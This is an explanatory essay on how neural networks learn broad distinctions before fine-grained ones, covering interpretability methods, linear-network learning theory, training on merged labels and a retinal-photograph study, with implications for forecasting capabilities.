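# How neural networks acquire fine-grained concepts, and what this implies for capability timelines

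## What is a fine-grained concept, and how can we tell that a network has one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise faces, play chess and, in the form of large language models, produce the text of chatbots. During training, a network learns to respond differently to different kinds of input. It tends to learn broad distinctions first, such as between animals and vehicles. Finer ones, such as between canaries and robins, tend to come later, and some never come. Researchers study this order partly to understand how networks work, and partly because it bears on how soon AI systems will gain particular new abilities, useful or dangerous.

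*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified across different contexts. People may not have a word for it. A more practical definition for testing is that a network has a concept when its internal state or its behaviour reliably tracks a distinction. This doesn't imply that the network understands the distinction as a person would.

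### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is a new list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. The last layer's list is the output, and the lists in between are the network's internal activity. The weights start out random, and a large language model has billions of them.

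Gradient descent makes the random weights useful. The training program runs the network on an example with a known right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next example, millions of times.

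The lecture notes of Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, give the update for the simplest possible network, one that only forms a weighted sum of its inputs:

new weights = old weights − step size × (prediction − target) × input

Suppose the input is (1, 0), the weights are (0.2, 0.5), the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The prediction is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low, so the first weight rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The second weight stays at 0.5 because its input is zero. In this network, a weight changes only on examples where its input is nonzero. Something similar holds in deep networks, though less cleanly, and it matters a great deal for concepts that are needed for few examples.

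A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average surprise per token. Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

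Take the sentence "The bird in the cage was a ...". If the model spreads its probability equally over eight bird names, the right name has a probability of one in eight and the loss at that position is 3 bits. If the model splits it equally between canary and goldfinch, the loss is 1 bit. A concept that distinguishes the two can remove that last bit, but only if the earlier text contains a clue to which bird it is, and often it doesn't. Every body of text has some unpredictability, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that trains a model on particle data in the same way, sets out the standard result that the loss cannot fall below this floor. More context lowers the expected loss towards the floor, as *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) derives for text whose statistics stay stable.

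A distinction saves bits only on the tokens where the model has to make it. The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on individual words, and *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses this decomposition to measure how much each word in the vocabulary contributes. Suppose a broad distinction saves 2 bits on one token in a hundred, and a fine one saves 1 bit on one token in ten thousand. The broad distinction lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits and the fine one by 0.0001 bits. The broad distinction therefore reduces the loss 200 times as much, although the fine one may be far more useful to a bird-keeper.

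Developers call this first and broadest stage of training pretraining. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts it with mid-training and post-training, which modify a next-token predictor for useful tasks. One important method of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score for the result. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows that each pretraining update raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives only because all probabilities must add up to one. RL can also penalise a bad choice directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at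 the time of use.

### Subtle, rare and composite

"Fine-grained" covers several different difficulties, and it pays to keep them apart.

A concept is subtle when it separates cases that look almost alike. The distinction between canaries and goldfinches is subtle because both are small songbirds with some yellow in their plumage, and most of what is true of one is true of the other. A concept is rare when few examples need it. The road sign that warns of a ford is easy to understand, but a driver can go for years without seeing one. A concept is composite when it depends on other concepts. To apply the offside rule in football, a person has to tell attackers from defenders, find the second-last defender and identify the moment when a teammate plays the ball. These kinds overlap, so a rare tumour that looks like a harmless mole is both rare and subtle.

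Composite concepts can be hard to learn because their parts, taken separately, may carry no information about the whole. Consider a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp's state depends on both switches together, so someone who watches only one learns nothing about the lamp. Theodosis treats the general version, known as parity, in which there are *d* switches, a secret subset of them controls the lamp, and flipping any one switch in the subset flips the lamp. Whenever the subset contains more than one switch, no weighted sum of the switch positions has any correlation with the lamp. A small network can compute the right answer, and ordinary algebra can recover the subset from about 2*d* examples, but gradient descent makes almost no progress. The squared size of the part of each update that points to the right subset is, on average, smaller by a factor of about 2^*d*, the number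 of possible subsets. With 50 switches, that factor is roughly a million billion.

Parity is an extreme case, and most composite concepts are probably easier to learn. Each part of the offside rule helps to predict other sentences about football, so gradient descent has a signal for learning the parts before it can learn the rule. Parity still shows why the distinction between kinds of concept matters, because more examples are the obvious way to teach a network a rare concept but would do very little for a concept whose parts give no signal.

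### Four ways of testing for a concept

The simplest way to test whether a model separates canaries from robins is to ask it a few hundred questions about them and count the right answers. Barez and colleagues point out that such behavioural tests are fast and need few resources, and for most purposes an investigation should start with them. But two networks can give identical answers by different computations. A network that responded only to the word "cage" would pass every test until one described an escaped canary. Test questions that leaked into the training text also inflate scores. A failed test is inconclusive too, since another wording might have drawn out the right answer. According to Barez and colleagues, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

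To probe a network, an experimenter runs it on many sentences about canaries and many about robins, records the internal activity at one layer, and fits a simple classifier, usually just a weighted sum, to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The experimenter then tests the classifier on sentences that were not used to fit it. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), found that categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

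A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network, but the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the concept. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the probe was flexible enough to fit almost anything. A probe can also fail when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a probe that could draw curved boundaries recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than straight-line probes, which had missed some of the structure.

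Both of these tests require the experimenter to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, so researchers can use it to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that learns to express the first one's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary that it also learns. Training penalises it for reconstructing the activity inaccurately and for using many features at once. People, or other language models, then examine the inputs that most strongly activate each feature and try to identify what it represents.

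Sparse autoencoders may miss fine-grained concepts, though. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an autoencoder as dividing a fixed number of dictionary entries among the patterns in a network's activity. When every pattern is either present or absent, the autoencoder does best by covering the most frequent patterns first, so the rarest may get no entries. When some patterns vary continuously, like a position on a circle, it can keep lowering its loss by assigning more and more entries to one common pattern, which leaves fewer for the rare ones. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this badly.

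A larger dictionary also tends to split features. An entry for "bank" may become separate entries for investment banks and river banks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that larger autoencoders may learn narrower, composed concepts because these make the description sparser, not only because the smaller dictionary missed something. So a finer feature can appear because the experimenter used a larger dictionary, with no change in the network. Rare features are also less stable. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, and that frequent, clear features survive best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, note that there is no ground truth for a language model's concepts to check these features against.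 They trained probes on autoencoder features and found that simpler methods achieved similar results where the features had looked most promising. A feature is therefore a useful lead when looking for a rare concept, but weak evidence that the network has one.

None of these methods shows that the network uses the information it contains. *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses that a direction in the internal activity can be readable yet have no effect on the output. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to intervene on the activity. In activation patching, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains, the experimenter runs the network on a clean prompt and stores its activity, then runs it on an altered prompt while overwriting some of the activity with the stored values. Suppose the clean prompt is about a canary and the altered one is about a robin.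 If the patched network completes the robin prompt as though it were about a canary, the overwritten part carried the distinction and later layers relied on it. Probing first and then intervening has become standard. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) cites work that did this with the chess program Leela Chess Zero. A probe could read the best move several turns ahead from the network's activity, and patching showed that the output depended on that information in certain positions.

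Interventions can also mislead. A network often stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing. Forcing a new answer does not show that the experimenter recreated the network's own representation, a gap that *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets out to measure. Sometimes the intervention does not work at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers could read a model's eventual answer from its activity before the model stated it, but when they tried to push the activity towards a different answer, the answer changed in none of 400 cases. They seem right to have called this result uninterpretable, rather than evidence that the model did not use the information, because the push was meant to check that their method could change answers at all.

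### Concepts and competences

A competence is the ability to do a job, such as diagnosing a fault, finding a flaw in a program, or refereeing a match. It requires reliably using many concepts together.

A model can define a concept correctly and still be much worse at applying it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models of the time to do both. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but performance dropped sharply when they had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. In people, a good explanation is better evidence of competence. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that we ask others to explain a principle or handle a counterfactual because this is a quick way to judge how robust their competence is without a long record of past performance. This presumably works because people who can explain a concept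 can usually apply it too. The 2025 models failed to do so often enough to make definitions a poor test, and newer models need to be tested again.

Small differences in reliability also compound when a job depends on many distinctions. Suppose a job takes 20 separate distinctions, that one mistake spoils it, and that mistakes are independent. At 95% reliability on each distinction, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 82% of the time. Independence is a crude assumption, but even without it, a modest improvement on each distinction can turn an unusable system into a useful one. Compounding also helps explain uneven performance. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international assessment, described general-purpose systems that excelled in complex contexts and still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects,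 so we can't reliably infer which distinctions a network lacks from how hard a task is for people.

Predicting when a model will gain an ability therefore requires knowing in what order and how quickly it learns concepts. If a dangerous piece of laboratory work needs thirty distinctions and a model is reliable on twenty-nine, it will become competent only when it is reliable on the thirtieth. The average loss will give little warning of this, because the missing distinction may account for only a ten-thousandth of a bit. This is true even if scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data or computing grow, predict the average very well. A forecaster also needs to know what kind of concept is missing, since a model may learn a rare one from more text but may need to learn the parts of a composite one first. Researchers can measure some of this by running the same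 test on checkpoints, which are copies of a network that developers save at many moments of its training. The results show when the network learned a given distinction and what it had already learned.

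## Why do networks learn broad distinctions before subtle ones?

Tests on checkpoints can show that a network separated animals from plants before it separated canaries from robins, but not why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) offers an explanation based on a network small enough to analyse exactly. In that network, gradient descent learns distinctions faster when they account for more of the training data, as broad ones usually do.

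### A network simple enough to solve

The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Its input, x, identifies an item such as a canary. The weight matrix W1 turns the input into internal activity, and the weight matrix W2 turns that activity into predictions about the item's properties:

predictions = W2 × W1 × x

Multiplying by two matrices in a row gives the same result as multiplying by their product, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it does change how the network learns, because each layer's updates depend on the other layer's current weights.

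In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues trained this network on four living things with seven properties, roughly as follows (1 means that the item has the property):

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

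Learning depends on the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each property is associated with each item, averaged over the training examples. Here the matrix is the table multiplied by a constant.

The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items with the properties that go with it, and its singular value, *s*, measures its strength. In this table, the strongest mode (*s* of about 2.65) covers what all four items have in common. The next mode (*s* of about 1.73) separates animals, which move, from plants, which have roots. Two weaker modes, each with *s* = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

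Suppose we add a robin to the table and give each of the two birds one extra property, its colour. The singular values are then about 1.95 for animals against plants, 1.22 for birds against fish, and 1 for canary against robin. A distinction has a large singular value when it sorts both many items and many properties. The mode that separates canaries from robins is weak because they share so many properties that telling them apart corrects few predictions. Rare items also tend to have weak modes, because the matrix is an average over examples.

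A hand-made table could be a special case, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed data generated by a simple model of evolution. Each property starts with a random value at the root of a family tree and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so close relatives tend to have similar properties. The team proved that the singular values shrink with each level down the tree. If every branch splits into the same number of smaller ones, learning time grows exponentially with depth. With four-way splits, each level takes roughly twice as long to learn as the one above it.

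### How fast the network learns each distinction

Let *a* be the strength with which the network currently expresses a mode. It starts near zero and ends at *s*. The mode has to pass through both layers, with a strength *c* in W1 and *d* in W2, so *a* = *cd*. Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to the other one and to the error that remains:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

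Time *t* counts passes through the training data, and τ is a constant that is larger when the step size is smaller. If the network starts from small random weights, *c* and *d* are roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the remaining error. The factor *a* keeps growth slow at the start, when neither layer expresses the mode much. The strength therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate of 2s/τ, and levels off as it approaches *s*. With a₀ as the starting strength, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

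a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time that a mode takes to grow from a₀ to some later strength a_f is

t = (τ/2s) ln[a_f(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a_f))]

A broad distinction with *s* = 4 and a starting strength of 0.001 is half learned when *a* reaches 2. The fraction inside the logarithm is 3,999, and its logarithm is about 8.29. Dividing by 2s = 8 gives a time of about 1.04τ. For a finer distinction with *s* = 1 and the same starting strength, the logarithm is about 6.91, and dividing by 2 gives about 3.45τ. When the broad distinction is half learned, the finer one has reached less than 1% of its final strength.

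| Example of a distinction | Assumed s | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 4 | 1.04τ | 0.69τ |
| Bird or fish | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary or robin | 0.25 | 11.03τ | 0.69τ |

Halving *s* nearly doubles the learning time, because the logarithm changes little. The finer distinction also has less effect on the loss. Fully learning a mode lowers the squared error in proportion to *s*², so the mode with *s* = 1 removes a sixteenth as much error as the mode with *s* = 4.

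The last column of the table is for a shallow network, which has a single weight matrix. Its modes follow a different equation, in which *b* is the strength of the mode:

τ db/dt = s − b

In the shallow network, a mode's growth no longer speeds up as the network learns more of it. Every mode covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time, so broad and fine distinctions emerge together. The shallow network eventually learns the same distinctions as the two-layer one, without passing through a stage where it can distinguish birds from fish but not canaries from robins.

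### Mistakes between the stages

The two-layer network also makes temporary mistakes that don't come from any training example. Saxe and colleagues tracked its prediction for whether a salmon can fly, and their table has only four items, so the sum can be redone by hand.

When the network has learned only what all four items have in common, it predicts the average for every item. One of the four items flies, so its prediction for whether the salmon flies is 0.25. It then learns to separate animals from plants. One of the two animals flies, so the prediction rises to 0.5, even though no salmon in the training data flies. The prediction falls to 0 when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon.

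Gradient descent can temporarily increase the error on a single fact because it lowers the total error. When the network separates animals from plants, its squared error on whether a salmon can fly rises from 0.0625 to 0.25, but its total squared error on flying, across all four items, falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Saxe and colleagues proved that this temporary rise never happens in the shallow network, since each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right answer. They compare these temporary errors to the false beliefs of young children, some of whom say that worms have bones.

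Generalisation becomes narrower in the same way. Suppose someone teaches the network a new fact about canaries by adjusting only the weights that lead to that fact. Before the network can tell canaries from salmon, its internal activity is the same for both, so the new fact carries over to salmon at full strength. After it has learned the distinction, the carry-over falls to about 0.37 for this table, according to Saxe and colleagues' formula. A checkpoint from early in training may therefore apply a fact about one bird to every animal. This error can occur even when the training data are correct, and more training on the same data can be enough to fix it.

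### Stages in larger networks

The equations resemble an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. But the simulation used a toy data set, so it is weak evidence about networks that learn from photographs or text.

Better evidence comes from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabeled images. In a common version, the network receives two random crops of the same picture and learns to give them similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe an image. The loss also encourages varied embeddings across the collection, since otherwise the network could give every picture the same one. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linear model of this training.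 Starting from small weights, the model learns its embedding one dimension at a time, with the strongest pattern in the data first. Learning a pattern of strength γ takes a time of about ln(1/a₀)/(8γ), where a₀ is the pattern's starting size as a fraction of its final size. Up to a constant factor, this time depends on strength in the same way as in the two-layer network.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with three widely used self-supervised methods. With small initial weights, the loss fell in clear steps, and each step added a dimension to the embedding. With standard initial weights and learning rates, the steps were less sharp, and for at least two of the methods the network seemed to learn a few dimensions at a time. They did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

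The result shows that staged learning still occurs in a deep, nonlinear network under nearly normal conditions. It also shows that stages don't require depth, because the linear model has only one layer of weights and its stages come from the loss function. The link to concepts is looser, because a new embedding dimension is a new way in which images can differ and may not match a category that people have named.

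In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what image networks use at each point in training. They trained networks on ordinary labelled images and tested them on altered ones. Some alterations changed only simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. For example, a picture of a bird might be given the averages and pair correlations of trucks but still look much like a bird. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these images to the class that had supplied the statistics, compared with 10% expected by chance. By the end of training, at step 65,536, this rate had often fallen below chance in such tests, because the networks had come to rely on more complex patterns.

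In a second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that shared these simple statistics with a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The fake aeroplanes and birds looked nothing like aeroplanes or birds to people, but partly trained networks classified them well above chance. Accuracy peaked earlier on images that matched only the averages than on images that also matched the correlations. Language models similarly learned the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs.

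These experiments give a second reason why subtle distinctions come late, besides the hierarchy of categories. Averages may be enough to tell many ships from frogs, but cats and dogs have similar colours and appear in similar places, so telling them apart takes more complex patterns. An early checkpoint that labels most aeroplanes correctly may be relying only on blue backgrounds.

### Why learning pauses and then speeds up

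In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) try to explain staged learning across many kinds of network. Their explanation centres on saddles, which are settings of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, but some nearby settings have lower loss. Near a saddle, the weight updates are tiny, so the loss barely changes for a while, then drops quickly once the network moves away.

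At these saddles, a large network behaves like a smaller one. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A unit whose weights are all zero contributes nothing and, in many architectures, stays at zero. A network with a hundred units can therefore stall at the best solution available to a network with one working unit. Zhang and colleagues show that training can move from one such point to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time.

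In this account, a solution is simple when it needs few units, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture. In an image network, the units may be kernels, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the picture. In a language model, they may be attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. In a linear network like that of Saxe and colleagues, a solution is simpler when the network expresses fewer modes.

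The stages also have different causes in different architectures. In linear networks they come from the data, because strong modes outgrow weak ones. When Zhang and colleagues made all the singular values equal, every plateau disappeared except the one at the start. In a simplified form of attention, plateaus remained even with equal singular values. A unit's growth rate in that model depends roughly on the square of its size, so small differences in the random initial weights become large ones. For example, if dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, while one that starts at 0.008 is still below 0.04.

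A plateau in a training curve is therefore not good evidence that the data contain a hierarchy of concepts. The random starting weights may account for part of its length. Adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened the plateaus because having more random starting weights made the gaps between them smaller. Adding units to a linear network had little effect on plateau length. If full-sized language models behave like the simplified attention model, larger ones might move between stages faster for a reason unrelated to seeing more data.

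That remains uncertain, because the analysis of movement between saddles covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues saw stages in simulations of deeper networks, but they only conjecture which kind will occur. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* adds some support in the case of ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero. It proves that the fastest way out of the saddle at zero weights favours deeper layers whose weights are dominated by a single mode, and suggests that later learning also moves from saddle to saddle.

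### When a finer distinction comes first, or never

All of these derivations depend on how training starts. In the two-layer network, raising the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the time between learning the *s* = 4 mode and the *s* = 1 mode from about 2.4τ to 0.6τ. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random weights shorten the plateaus, and that very large ones generally remove the stages. The steps in ResNet-50 are blurred but visible, so standard initial weights seem to lie between these extremes. The equations also don't describe a network that has already learned a good deal, so we can infer little from them about the order in which a pretrained language model learns during post-training.

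The sharp contrast between deep and shallow networks also depends on the assumption that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and correlated inputs make even a one-layer network learn some patterns faster than others.

Linearity is a more serious restriction. If a linear network had to predict the staircase lamp from its two switches, the singular value would be zero and learning would never start. The theory explains why subtle distinctions come late, and partly explains why rare ones do too, but it doesn't cover composite concepts whose parts predict nothing on their own.

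Even within the theory, broad distinctions don't always come first. Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which mid-level categories, such as birds and fish, had opposite properties instead of merely different ones. The middle level then had the largest singular values, and the network learned it before the broader category of animals. They connect this to the finding that people learn names like "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". The network first learns the distinction with the strongest statistical pattern, which is usually the broadest one in data shaped like a family tree.

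Some distinctions never emerge. Saxe and colleagues calculated when the network can find a category hidden in noisy data. In a collection of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with moderate noise, it can learn a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties. A category of 30 items that tend to share 30 properties falls below the threshold, so the network misses it. Longer training on the same data would not help, because the noise hides the pattern.

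A simpler feature can also make a finer one unnecessary. If a network can recognise every canary in its training data by the cage, it may never learn what a canary looks like. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* describes experiments on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest. When the experimenters scrambled the complex features, the networks still classified perfectly, but when they scrambled the simplest one, performance fell to chance. Presumably the simplest feature had already removed nearly all the error, leaving little for gradient descent to reduce by learning the others.

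A network's design partly determines which features count as simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks whose specialised activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, lead them to favour complex solutions over simple ones. Human judgement is a poor guide to the order in which networks learn distinctions, since partly trained networks could sort fake aeroplanes that no person would recognise. Predicting which of two distinctions a network will learn first requires measuring how strongly each appears in the training data and knowing which patterns the architecture learns easily.

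## Do networks learn distinctions that nobody labelled?

If every canary and every robin in an image network's training data has the label "bird", the loss never directly rewards the network for telling them apart. Networks often separate such cases anyway, and how well they do so depends largely on whether the separation helps them predict the labels they were given.

### Training on merged labels

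Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by hiding labels they already had. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning. For example, aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, and deer and trucks shared another. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the five merged labels until it classified every training picture correctly.

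In the experiment, the last-layer activity gathered into five groups, but each group still contained two smaller clusters, one for each original class, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. This was surprising because, late in training, the last-layer activity for all pictures with the same label usually shrinks towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. After a complete collapse, nothing in the last layer would distinguish a dog from an aeroplane.

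To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues took the network's last-layer activity for the pictures under each merged label, compressed it to two dimensions, and split it into two clusters with a clustering algorithm. They then trained a linear classifier with the clusters as labels. On new pictures, the classifier recovered the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers used the fact that each merged label covered exactly two classes, and they matched clusters to class names in whichever way scored best. Both choices helped, but there are only 32 ways to match the clusters to the classes across the five labels, so luck can't explain the result.

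The ten clusters also appeared earlier in training than the collapse into five. When Yang and colleagues instead randomly split each class into two labels, making 20 in total, the activity again moved towards ten clusters first. The early structure therefore seems to come from the pictures, and the labels reshape it later.

Dogs and aeroplanes make this an easy test, though, because they look so different that a network probably needs separate patterns for each just to give both the same label. A harder test uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 natural groups of five. After training on the group labels, ResNet-18 separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but it did not clearly separate bicycles from motorcycles, or crabs from lobsters. It separated the classes much better when they were grouped at random, so subtle distinctions were the most likely to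 be lost. The architecture also mattered, since an older design called VGG showed no such hidden structure even with the merged CIFAR-10 labels.

### What coarse labels leave out

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how a network can fail to learn a distinction that is plainly visible in its training pictures. In the model, a picture is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole broad class, such as the shape of a cat's ears. Others contain a feature of the subclass, such as the fur of a particular breed, and the rest contain noise. Both kinds of feature are equally strong wherever they appear.

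Suppose the training pictures show 50 equally common cat breeds, all labelled only "cat". Ears appear in every ordinary cat picture, but the fur of any one breed appears in only one picture in 50. The ear detectors therefore grow about 50 times as fast as the detectors for Persian fur. Once ears are enough to classify nearly all the pictures, little error remains to strengthen the fur detectors. With *k* breeds, the response to a breed's fur ends up about 1/*k* as strong as the response to ears.

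Hong and colleagues prove that such a network makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures but many on hard ones, where the ears are out of view and something distracting is present. Training for longer doesn't fix this within any practical time, but training with breed labels does. Among pictures labelled "Persian", ears and Persian fur are equally common, so the network's detectors for the two features grow at similar speeds and it learns both. The proof assumes that the training set contains no hard pictures, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the effect.

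They also tested the idea on real photographs in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023). They pretrained image networks on ImageNet-21k, a very large labelled collection, and varied only how finely the labels divided the images. They then trained each network further on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and measured its accuracy there.

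| Number of labels in pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained on ImageNet-1k alone reached 77.91% accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k with 519 coarse labels therefore did not improve accuracy, although that dataset has about ten times as many pictures. The comparison is not entirely fair to the coarse labels, because the final task required finer distinctions than those labels did.

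A second experiment avoids that problem. Hong and colleagues used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, and made the final task a choice between 11 broad groups. Finer labels still reduced errors until there were roughly a thousand of them. With more labels than that, errors rose again, and giving every picture its own label worked very badly. Random labels were the worst of the alternatives. So fine labels help only when they consistently correspond to something in the pictures and each has enough examples.

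The two studies are compatible because they consider different kinds of groups. Yang and colleagues recovered hidden classes from coarse labels, but they hid only two classes under each label, and the two had little in common that could serve as a shortcut. Hong and colleagues proved that networks learn subclasses poorly from coarse labels when each label covers many subclasses with a shared feature that is enough to identify the label in nearly every picture. The natural groups in CIFAR-100 fall between these cases, and so do the results.

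The studies also measure different things. A clustering algorithm can recover a distinction from small differences in a network's activity, but to get a hard picture right, the network must respond to the distinction strongly enough to decide the answer. A network's activity may therefore reveal a distinction even if the network fails whenever the answer depends on it.

### The next word as a label

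Language models get fine-grained labels without anyone annotating the text. Each next token serves as a label, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. An encyclopedia that mentions a canary's yellow plumage and a robin's red breast labels the two birds separately by using different words. In Hong and colleagues' terms, the names "canary" and "robin" work like breed labels, which a loss based only on "bird" would not include.

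The comparison is limited because the theorem covers a small image network and because many word choices are nearly arbitrary, such as "began" instead of "started". Fine labels also don't make rare words more common, so a model still gets few updates from a bird that the text rarely names.

Next-token prediction can also reward distinctions that the text never names. Suppose that half of a collection's authors are British and half American, but nothing in the text labels their nationality. The British authors write "lorry" 80% of the time and otherwise "truck", while the Americans write "lorry" 2% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can do no better than give "lorry" a probability of 41%, which leaves an average surprise of about 0.98 bits per choice. A model that infers nationality from earlier spellings, such as "colour", lowers that average to about 0.43 bits.

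The same reasoning applies to an author's region, profession or identity. If slight cues in a text help to predict its later words, tracking them lowers the loss. This is a reason to expect models to make such inferences, but we can't use it to predict how accurate a particular model will be, because that depends on how much the cues reveal and how often the model has seen them. Telling two authors apart doesn't lower the loss if their habits are identical.

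A cue may also reveal the source of a document instead of its author. If all the British texts in a collection came from one website, a model could lower its loss by recognising the site's formatting. A fair test of whether it had learned to recognise an author's nationality would need British authors from other sites, writing on the same subjects as the Americans.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

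In the merged-label experiments, people could see the distinctions that they withheld from the network. In some medical studies, by contrast, experimenters train the network on labels from patients' records that no expert knows how to read from the images.

The best-known early case is a 2017 study of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two further sets of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on both sets. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the larger set, the networks also estimated age to within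 about 3.3 years on average, while guessing the average age would have been off by about 7.1 years.

Ophthalmologists knew of no way to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. The later study *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they do no better than chance.

Poplin and colleagues looked for shortcuts by mapping the image regions that mattered most for each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This is mildly reassuring, because a camera artefact would be more likely to appear at the edge of the picture. But the maps don't show what the pattern in a region is, and they came from separate, smaller networks.

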